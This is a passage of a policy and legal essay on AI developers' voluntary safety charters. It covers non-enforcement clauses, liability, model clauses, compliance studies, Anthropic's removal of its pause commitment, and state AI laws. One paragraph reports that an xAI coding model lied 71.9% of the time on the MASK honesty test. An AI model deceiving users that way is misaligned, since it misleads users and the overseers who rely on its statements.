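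Anthropic's two safety documents provide the most direct evidence for the first premise. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies, describes the SB 53 compliance framework as much thinner than the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, also judged the voluntary policy more comprehensive.

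So the company promised more where the state could not fine it for falling short, as the first premise predicts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives a more innocent explanation, that the company wants to keep the policy focused on its most important measures and deal with legal requirements elsewhere. Either way, a non-enforcement clause could not have removed the threat of a fine under SB 53.

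In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky (2026), who helped to devise such policies in 2023 and led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, objects to people treating any loosening of a safety policy as dishonourable. He writes that if he had seen it that way himself, he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first version. He was not talking about lawsuits, so the prospect of being held to a promise can evidently make companies promise less even when only their reputation is at stake, and a non-enforcement clause does not change that.

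### How much of the fear would a clause remove?

The plaintiff in *Fonda* was suing for negligence and wanted to use the rules as proof, and the Minnesota court was worried about their use as evidence. If developers hold back for the reason the court gave, a clause that bars lawsuits on the charter but leaves it usable as evidence does not address that reason.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to publish a testing promise, and its lawyers estimate the expected legal cost. These figures are invented:

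| Source of the cost | No clause | Clause bars suits on the charter | Charter also kept out of negligence cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| People suing on the promise itself | $1 million | $0 | $0 |
| Negligence cases that use it as evidence | $6 million | $6 million | $0 |
| Regulators | $3 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Total | $10 million | $9 million | $3 million |

If publishing the promise is worth $5 million to the developer in sales, recruitment and goodwill, the developer publishes only in the third case. But it generally cannot bring about that case by itself, because it does not control what courts admit as evidence. The clause it can write changes its decision only if publishing is worth between $9 million and $10 million.

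The case for the clause would be stronger with other figures. A developer with millions of subscribers might face all of them in one class action for breach of contract. Its lawyers could reasonably find that prospect more alarming than an occasional negligence case, even if they thought it unlikely. The second premise is therefore strongest for promises that customers might claim as contract terms, and weakest for promises about accidents to strangers.

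Some people would not want to remove the remaining risk. Wildeford says in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that one advantage of voluntary commitments is that they can become industry best practice, which injured people can then cite in negligence claims. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that detailed commitments may expose a company to liability, but regard this as part of the accountability that safety frameworks should provide. On this view, a clause that fully reassured developers would defeat one of the purposes of a charter.

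### Do published promises change what developers do?

Karnofsky offers the best evidence that unenforceable promises can change what developers do. He believes that Anthropic's policy led it to make its models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) than it otherwise would have, at least for requests related to chemical and biological weapons. Researchers prioritized classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges, largely because of pressure from the policy. Deploying them also required cooperation from many teams with other priorities. He thinks the policy worked mainly because everyone at the company knew that its leaders had publicly declared the goal and that falling short would be embarrassing.

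Karnofsky is less sure that the effort was the best use of people's time. He calls the policy's effect on information security mixed, because focusing on preventing model theft may have drawn attention away from more ordinary weaknesses. He was defending a policy with looser promises, so it suited him to conclude that strict ones had not been necessary. But his account is specific, and it describes a promise that changed conduct without any threat of court action.

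Promises also give outsiders something to check. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. Outsiders could spot this discrepancy only because xAI had published the threshold. xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in models that act on their own, as coding models often do.

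Such scrutiny may have no consequences. In February 2026 OpenAI classified GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable in cybersecurity. Gallagher reads OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards, at that level, against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI said the wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were meant for models that could also act independently over long periods. Two outside analysts concluded the wording was clear. Gallagher points out that no independent body could settle the dispute before the release.

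### How well companies kept the White House and Seoul commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the fullest study of whether companies keep such promises, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched public evidence up to the end of 2024 to see whether each of 16 signatories had met them. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 75.6% of the time, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

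The average score was 53%. Companies did best where a promise suited their commercial interests. All 16 reported what their models could do, which is also a way of advertising them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with the government. On protecting model weights from theft, 11 companies scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but that doesn't fit the individual scores it describes.)

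A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its security. Some high scores are also misleading. Most companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and audio, often because they made no models that produced either. The study also can't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour, since they may have done some of these things anyway.

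At the Seoul summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty signatories never published a framework. Stelling and colleagues name six that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, and assess the twelve companies that had.

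| | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Seoul frameworks (Stelling and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| What the score measures | Public evidence that the company did what it promised | What the framework commits the company to do |
| Companies | 16 | 12 |
| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0% to 100% |
| Median | 50% | 18% |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, 34% |
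| Lowest | Apple, 13% | Cohere, 8% |

The two sets of scores are not comparable. Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and describe them as aspirational. A developer could score well for its framework while ignoring it. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates that came third with 24%.

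xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the study, and both weakened some promises without clearly explaining why. xAI had promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but in the new version it said only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind had said it would update its safety arguments after release, but changed this to say they "may be updated if deemed necessary".

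These edits could support either side's argument. Promises that no customer could easily enforce became weaker within months, as the critics expect. But a lawyer who feared enforcement would also have replaced "will" with "may".

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, removed that commitment.

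Anthropic said it made the change because of a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The company kept its existing protections and turned the more demanding ones into recommendations for the whole industry, which it said it could not commit to following alone. It also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a roadmap of safety goals that it described as "not hard commitments".

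Karnofsky's further reason is that the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged Anthropic if the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were not that capable, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. Ramakrishnan expects tort liability to have a similar effect, but this pressure came from a penalty Anthropic had set for itself.

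The timing supports the critics of unenforceable promises. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or slowing down nearly as much. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had in place and dropped the promise that could soon have forced such a delay.

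Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the old promise was always conditional, because a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund were critical of the change at first, but came to prefer it to leaving in place a promise that Anthropic would not have honoured. They still worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in return.

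Other critics object to what people had been led to believe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses passing the Sirens. He thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking a promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the company credit for announcing the change before it had to break the promise in practice. But he argues that people had relied on the promise and should now give less weight to the company's new ones.

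Not all readers had discounted the policy beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI companies, wrote that he had never believed in it, but staff had repeatedly told Habryka that he should hold Anthropic to it. A prominent non-enforcement clause might have made some readers more sceptical, but they could not have judged from it how likely Anthropic was to change its mind.

A right to sue probably would not have saved the promise, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy, and a court would normally have read the promise with that reservation. Even SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change. Enforcement can make a company follow its current promises or announce that it has changed them, but it usually cannot stop the company from changing them.

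Some conditional promises to pause remain. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, the company promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. One is when it has a clear lead over its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The other is when all the competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs. Version 3.4 was the fourth revision in less than five months, and not all the changes loosened the policy. One gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

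### What evidence would settle the question?

None of these studies compares charters that have a non-enforcement clause with charters that don't. A better test would follow developers that add a clause and similar developers that don't. Researchers could score how specific each charter was before and after, as Stelling and colleagues did, while auditors with access to company records checked which promises the developers kept. The most important promises would be those that forced a developer to delay a release or lose money.

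If fear of lawsuits keeps developers' promises vague, their charters should become more specific after they add a non-enforcement clause, and they should keep their costly promises about as often as before. If the critics are right, the charters may become more ambitious, but developers will break or withdraw more of the costly promises. If nothing changes, competition and the fear that a charter will be used as evidence probably matter more than the right to sue.

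Such a study would have two serious problems. First, developers that expect to break their promises have the most reason to add a clause, so low compliance afterwards would not prove that the clause caused it. Second, there are too few frontier developers for reliable statistics. An experiment on readers would be easier. Researchers could show business customers the same charter with and without the clause, and ask whether they would still run their own tests before connecting a model to machinery.

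Early drafts might reveal more about the developers. If a company's lawyers changed "will" to "may" and noted that they feared a contract claim, that would support the case for a non-enforcement clause. If they feared instead that a jury would see the promise in a negligence case, a clause that left the charter usable as evidence would not have reassured them. Outsiders will rarely see such notes, because legal privilege usually protects them.

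## Drafting a clause that bars lawsuits on the charter but leaves it as evidence

A developer may want to bar contract claims over its charter but accept that courts will consider the document when they judge its conduct. A clause can say this in three or four sentences. Its wording won't change most outcomes, which depend on rules the developer doesn't control, but a badly worded clause can cause an expensive dispute about what it excludes.

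### Four model clauses

These clauses are invented illustrations, not quotations from any developer's charter.

| Name | Wording |
|---|---|
| Silence | No clause |
| Copy of section 125A | "This charter has no legal force and shall not be considered in interpreting any contract or the law in force in any place." |
| Denial of rights | "This charter is not a contract or part of a contract. It gives nobody, including people who have no contract with us, a right to enforce it." |
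| Evidence clause | The denial of rights, followed by: "Anyone may use this charter, and any failure to follow it, as evidence of whether we took reasonable care. A failure does not by itself prove that we were careless." |

Unlike the Australian original, the copy of section 125A mentions contracts, because a company's charter is most likely to affect how courts read the company's own agreements. The denial of rights mentions people who have no contract with the developer, to block claims that the developer promised one person something for another's benefit. The last sentence of the evidence clause follows the British rule on the Highway Code, under which a breach of the Code can help to prove liability but does not automatically establish it.

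### One broken promise and three opponents

Suppose the developer in the warehouse case had promised in its charter, "An outside laboratory will test every model before we release it." The laboratory has no free slot until June, and the developer releases the model in May without the test. The logistics firm read the charter before signing up and relied on the promise instead of running its own tests. The model's unsafe command wrecks a $400,000 conveyor and injures the worker. The firm and the worker both sue in California, and the FTC opens an investigation. The developer's terms of service do not mention the charter and state that they are the entire agreement.

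| Clause | Logistics firm, suing on the promise | Injured worker, suing in negligence | FTC, alleging deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Probably loses, but has an arguable case (prediction) | Can use the charter as evidence (settled) | Can quote the promise against the developer (settled) |
| Copy of section 125A | Loses (settled) | Can probably use the charter, after a dispute about the clause (prediction) | The clause is no defence (settled) |
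| Denial of rights | Loses (settled) | Can use the charter as evidence (settled) | The clause is no defence (settled) |
| Evidence clause | Loses (settled) | Can use the charter, and the developer will struggle to object (prediction) | The clause is no defence (settled) |

"Settled" means courts have applied the rule to similar documents, such as staff handbooks, safety manuals and advertisements. "Prediction" means a court would have to extend the rule to a new situation. Whether the worker or the FTC would win is a prediction in every row.

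Silence lets the firm argue that the promise was part of its contract, although the entire-agreement term makes this difficult. The firm could also rely on promissory estoppel, since it reasonably acted on a clear promise. The other three clauses should defeat both arguments if the firm could easily see and understand them. None of the clauses affects the firm's separate negligence claim for its conveyor, in which it can use the charter just as the worker does.

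The worker's position is nearly the same in all four rows. California courts already admit a company's safety rules as evidence of due care. The copy of section 125A gives the developer's lawyer an argument for ignoring the charter. That argument would probably fail, but the worker would have to pay a lawyer to answer it.

Even with the charter in evidence, the worker must show that the outside test was worth its cost under Hand's formula and that it would have caught the fault. This is somewhat easier to prove for outside testing than for internal testing, because the worker's lawyer can demand the laboratory's price list and its record of the faults it has found in other models.

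The evidence clause matters more in states whose courts restrict the use of company rules as evidence. Virginia courts exclude them, and New York courts exclude those that demand more than reasonable care. Parties can usually waive objections to evidence, so a judge in either state might hold the developer to its published invitation to use the charter as evidence. But the judge might still exclude the charter because it would confuse the jury.

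The clause helps the worker more than the developer. A developer can waive its own objections to the charter as evidence but not the worker's, so if the developer offered the charter as proof of its own care, the worker could still object that it was hearsay.

None of the clauses helps against the FTC, because none discloses to buyers that the laboratory never saw the model. The FTC would still have to show that outside testing mattered to buyers, and the firm's decision to skip its own tests would be good evidence of that.

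A developer that adopts the evidence clause mostly gives up an argument it would have lost anyway. In return, it can answer the charge of insincerity that critics made against the Australian clauses. The plain denial of rights is safer for a developer that expects lawsuits in Virginia and cares more about winning them than about answering that charge.

### Promises that a developer can keep

The verb in a promise usually matters more than the clause attached to it. "We aim to have outside laboratories test our models" is hard to break, but it gives a buyer almost no information about the model on sale. "An outside laboratory will test every model before release" is more informative, but the developer breaks it as soon as it releases a model that the laboratory was too busy to test.

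The developer could improve the promise by adding what it will do if it skips the test: "If we release a model without this test, we will say so on the page where customers select it." It could then keep its word even in a month when it could not finish the test. The logistics firm would have known to run its own tests, and the FTC would have had little to complain about. The worker could still sue in negligence. Readers could also count how often the developer used the exception, and if it did so for every release, they would soon see that the promise was worthless.

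Claude's constitution mixes firm promises with hopes. Promises are easier to find and keep in a separate list, so a developer could leave the hopes in the main text and move the promises to a schedule that gives each one a deadline, a person responsible and a record that would prove the company had kept it. The schedule could state that customers should rely only on the promises it contains. This would help the developer defend against contract and deception claims over the rest of the charter, but a court could still use the rest as evidence of what the developer knew.

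A list would also help auditors, who can check whether a laboratory tested a model before May 1 but can hardly check whether it "takes testing seriously". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes a law that requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance.

References to outside standards also need careful drafting. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Rupolo v. Oshkosh Truck* (2013), in which a company's own documents referred to workplace safety rules and industry standards. They suggest these references supported an inference that the company considered the standards relevant, even though the parties disputed whether the standards formally applied. A developer that cites a testing standard in its charter, even just to sound rigorous, should expect a plaintiff's expert to compare its conduct with that standard.

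### Versions, marketing and terms of service

The developer should date every version of its charter and keep the old ones online. The worker's lawyer needs the version in force when the developer released the model in May, not a stricter one from August. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), one of the cases in Hurwitz and Lu's survey, the Supreme Court of Mississippi held that an electrical engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974.

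Developers should announce changes before they take effect. California lets large developers publish changes to their compulsory frameworks after making them, but a developer can set a stricter rule for its voluntary charter. It could promise that a weaker commitment will apply only to models released at least 30 days after it announces the change. Customers would then have time to arrange their own tests, and the developer could not weaken a commitment just before a release.

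The charter must also match what the sales team says. If a product page describes the model as "independently tested", a customer may be able to sue on that statement as a warranty, a promise about the product that forms part of the sale. Hurwitz and Lu report that in *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), a federal court in Maryland let an expert testify that a company had promoted its product as meeting industry standards without testing whether it did. The court considered this relevant to both the negligence and warranty claims.

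Terms of service can also contradict the evidence clause if they promise that the developer will follow its charter or bar customers from using the developer's publications in litigation. The safest approach is for the same person to approve all three documents on the same day.

### Withdrawing the invitation after an injury

Deleting the evidence clause a week after the accident would achieve little in California, because the worker could use the charter as evidence even without the clause. The developer would also have to keep the old version, since a company must preserve relevant documents once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit.

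The deletion might matter in Virginia, where the worker would need the developer's consent. The developer could argue that its invitation was part of a document that gives nobody any rights, so it was free to change its mind. The worker did not rely on the invitation, so would struggle to prove estoppel. A judge might still decide that the position the company had published on the day of the accident should govern. The weakness is in the drafting, because the first half of the evidence clause undermines the second.

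A developer that wants the invitation to last could add the sentence "We cannot withdraw this paragraph for anything that happens while this version is in force." It should also exempt the paragraph from the denial of rights. To make the paragraph binding, the developer could repeat it in its customer contracts and state there that injured people may enforce it. In England it could sign the paragraph as a deed, a formal document that can bind its author even if nobody gives anything in return.

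Withdrawing the invitation to use the charter as evidence could also embarrass the developer at trial. The federal rule against using later safety improvements to prove negligence covers only measures that would have made the injury less likely. Withdrawing the invitation would not have done that, so the rule probably wouldn't stop the worker's lawyer from telling the jury about it. The judge could still exclude the withdrawal as a distraction.

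### California's rule on AI audits

A statute, unlike a privately drafted clause, can set how every judge must treat a charter and can protect a developer from people who never agreed to its terms. A legislature has three main options. It can pass a rule of relevance, which lets parties use a document as evidence without making it decisive. It can create a presumption of reasonable care, which a plaintiff must overcome. Or it can create a safe harbour, which defeats the claim if the developer followed a named standard.

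California considered all three for outside assessments of AI models and enacted the weakest. The bill, SB 813, began as a safe harbour. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), private bodies chosen by the state's attorney general would have certified AI models, and certification would have been a defence to claims for personal injury and property damage, except claims of intentional misconduct. Legislators later reduced the defence to a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, then dropped the presumption, according to the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

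Governor Gavin Newsom signed the final version on September 9, 2026. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the law does not create liability "solely for failure to comply with a standard". In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit's compliance with a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. These provisions are the closest American AI legislation has come to the Highway Code rule.

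The provision would not do much for the warehouse worker, because it covers only audits that took place, not charters, and the worker's complaint is that the promised test never happened. The worker would have to rely on the ordinary rules of evidence. The scheme is voluntary and takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, but the state has until January 1, 2028 to publish its criteria for auditors. It is unclear how many standards the law will identify. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed August amendments that removed a requirement for the state to develop minimum and advanced safety standards itself.

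A legislature could write a similar rule for charters: "A developer's failure to follow its published charter does not by itself make the developer liable, but any party to a civil case may use the failure to help prove or disprove liability." Unlike a company's clause, this rule would bind judges in a state such as Virginia. The rule would not give charters the authority of the Highway Code, which the government writes after consultation. For courts to give a charter that much weight, the legislature would have to require a similar process for writing it.

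### What a presumption of reasonable care would add

Plaintiffs in negligence cases already have to prove that the defendant was careless, so a presumption of reasonable care may add little to their burden. How much it adds depends on what the plaintiff must show to overcome it. If any good evidence of carelessness is enough, the worker is hardly worse off, but if the statute requires a particular kind of proof, the worker could lose a case that would otherwise succeed.

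Texas has a demanding version of the presumption for products that meet certain federal safety standards. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021), in which the court let the plaintiffs rebut the presumption with evidence that at least one of the standards did not adequately protect the public. Under a similar rule for AI charters, the worker would have to challenge the whole charter, which would take expert evidence about the entire industry, not just evidence of one skipped test.

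Michigan went further with prescription drugs. Hurwitz and Lu describe a statute that, with limited exceptions, protected makers of federally approved drugs from liability for injuries those drugs caused. Michigan's legislature repealed that protection in 2023. Even this protection required a public agency to have reviewed the specific drug, and no AI charter meets that condition.

### The Texas defence for companies that find their own violations

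The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* contains a safe harbour and a presumption that a person used reasonable care "as required under this chapter". Most of the chapter's prohibitions concern what a company intended, such as encouraging suicide or unlawful discrimination, so a presumption about care has little effect.

The safe harbour protects a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with a recognised framework for managing AI risk. The act names one such framework, the generative AI profile published by the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Because the company must also find the violation itself, the protection is narrower than Fryc's description of it as a defence for companies that comply with such a framework. A company can also qualify without following any framework if it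 finds the violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make its system misbehave.

This design rewards companies for looking for faults, which partly addresses Ramakrishnan's concern that liability discourages them from investigating. It also prevents a company from writing its own standard, because a private charter is not a nationally or internationally recognised framework. A charter that adopted NIST's profile could still help show that the company complied with that profile.

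The defence would not affect the worker's negligence claim in the warehouse dispute, which would go ahead under the general law. It applies only in cases brought by the Texas attorney general, who alone can enforce the chapter, with penalties of up to $200,000 for a violation that the company cannot cure.

### Safe harbours for developers that write their own standard

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), introduced in February as SB 3444, would give AI developers a safe harbour that depends on their own safety protocols. It would protect them from liability for "critical harms". These are disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, such as a biological attack that a model helped someone carry out. A developer would qualify only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly,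 had published a transparency report and a safety protocol, and had "adhered to" the protocol before releasing the model.

The bill lists the subjects that a protocol must cover but sets no standard for how well it must cover them. For example, the protocol must state "whether and how" outsiders will assess the model, so a developer could satisfy that item by stating that no outsiders will. Suppose one developer promises ten tests and runs nine, another promises three and runs all three, and their models cause identical disasters. The first loses its protection and the second keeps it, although the first was more careful.

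Fortune (2026) quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor, who called this "a very weak requirement" in return for "near total protection from liability". OpenAI supported the bill's approach, arguing that it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Weil's objection is persuasive because the bill would give developers a strong reason to keep their protocols vague and would remove the ordinary negligence claim in the cases where the losses are largest.

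Other proposals would let the industry set the standard collectively. Fryc reports that bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would shield developers from product liability lawsuits if, among other things, they tested their systems to industry best practices. This is better than letting each company choose its own test, but it would give an industry's customs more weight than Judge Hand gave them when he ruled against the tugs without radios.

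### Outside approval

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a safe harbour in which private organisations, rather than developers, set the safety standards. A government commission would license these organisations, which would certify developers that chose to take part and met the standards, and audit them every year. In return, the developers would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

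Ball compares AI to the telephone and electricity networks. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and he thinks it would be just as unreasonable to make AI developers pay for whatever people do with a general-purpose technology. He also thinks judges and juries are poorly placed to write the first safety standards, since they have no special expertise and see only the cases that reach them. The telephone comparison is weaker when a model makes the decision that injures someone. The warehouse worker's claim would probably survive under his proposal because the fault was in the model, although the developer might argue that connecting it to heavy machinery was misuse.

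Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. Under Ball's proposal, if a certifier ignored one developer's failings, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose its protection. This gives each developer a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But a commission might hesitate to use a power that also punishes companies that did nothing wrong. Ball acknowledges that revocation is a blunt measure, meant only for serious misconduct. He also offers a milder alternative, in which certification creates a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. This presumption could apply to all claims, or only to the largest disasters, such as those causing more than $500 million in property damage.

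The first version of SB 813 followed a similar plan, and the Senate committee's analysis shows weaknesses in outside approval. Prospective certifiers would have audited their own independence from the AI industry, and the attorney general could not have changed their certification plans. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, hoped to become a certifier. The defence depended on whether the model was certified when the injury occurred. The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation after a model it had certified caused significant harm, but the people whose injuries exposed the problem would still have faced the defence.

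Later laws deal with some of these problems. Under the final SB 813, assessors may charge market rates, but their pay cannot depend on the result. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the Illinois audit law requires auditors to be independent and suitably experienced, and gives them access to all necessary materials.

Even an independent auditor, if it checks only whether developers followed their own charters, would fail a developer that ran nine of its ten promised tests and pass one that promised only three and ran them all. A federal bill published by Rep. Trahan's office (2026) would require the very largest developers to hire government-licensed organisations to assess both whether their safety frameworks are adequate and whether they follow them. The assessors would report at least every six months and recommend corrections. A legislature that wants to give charters a presumption or a safe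 harbour should first require at least this kind of review, because otherwise the developers with the weakest charters would qualify for the protection most easily.
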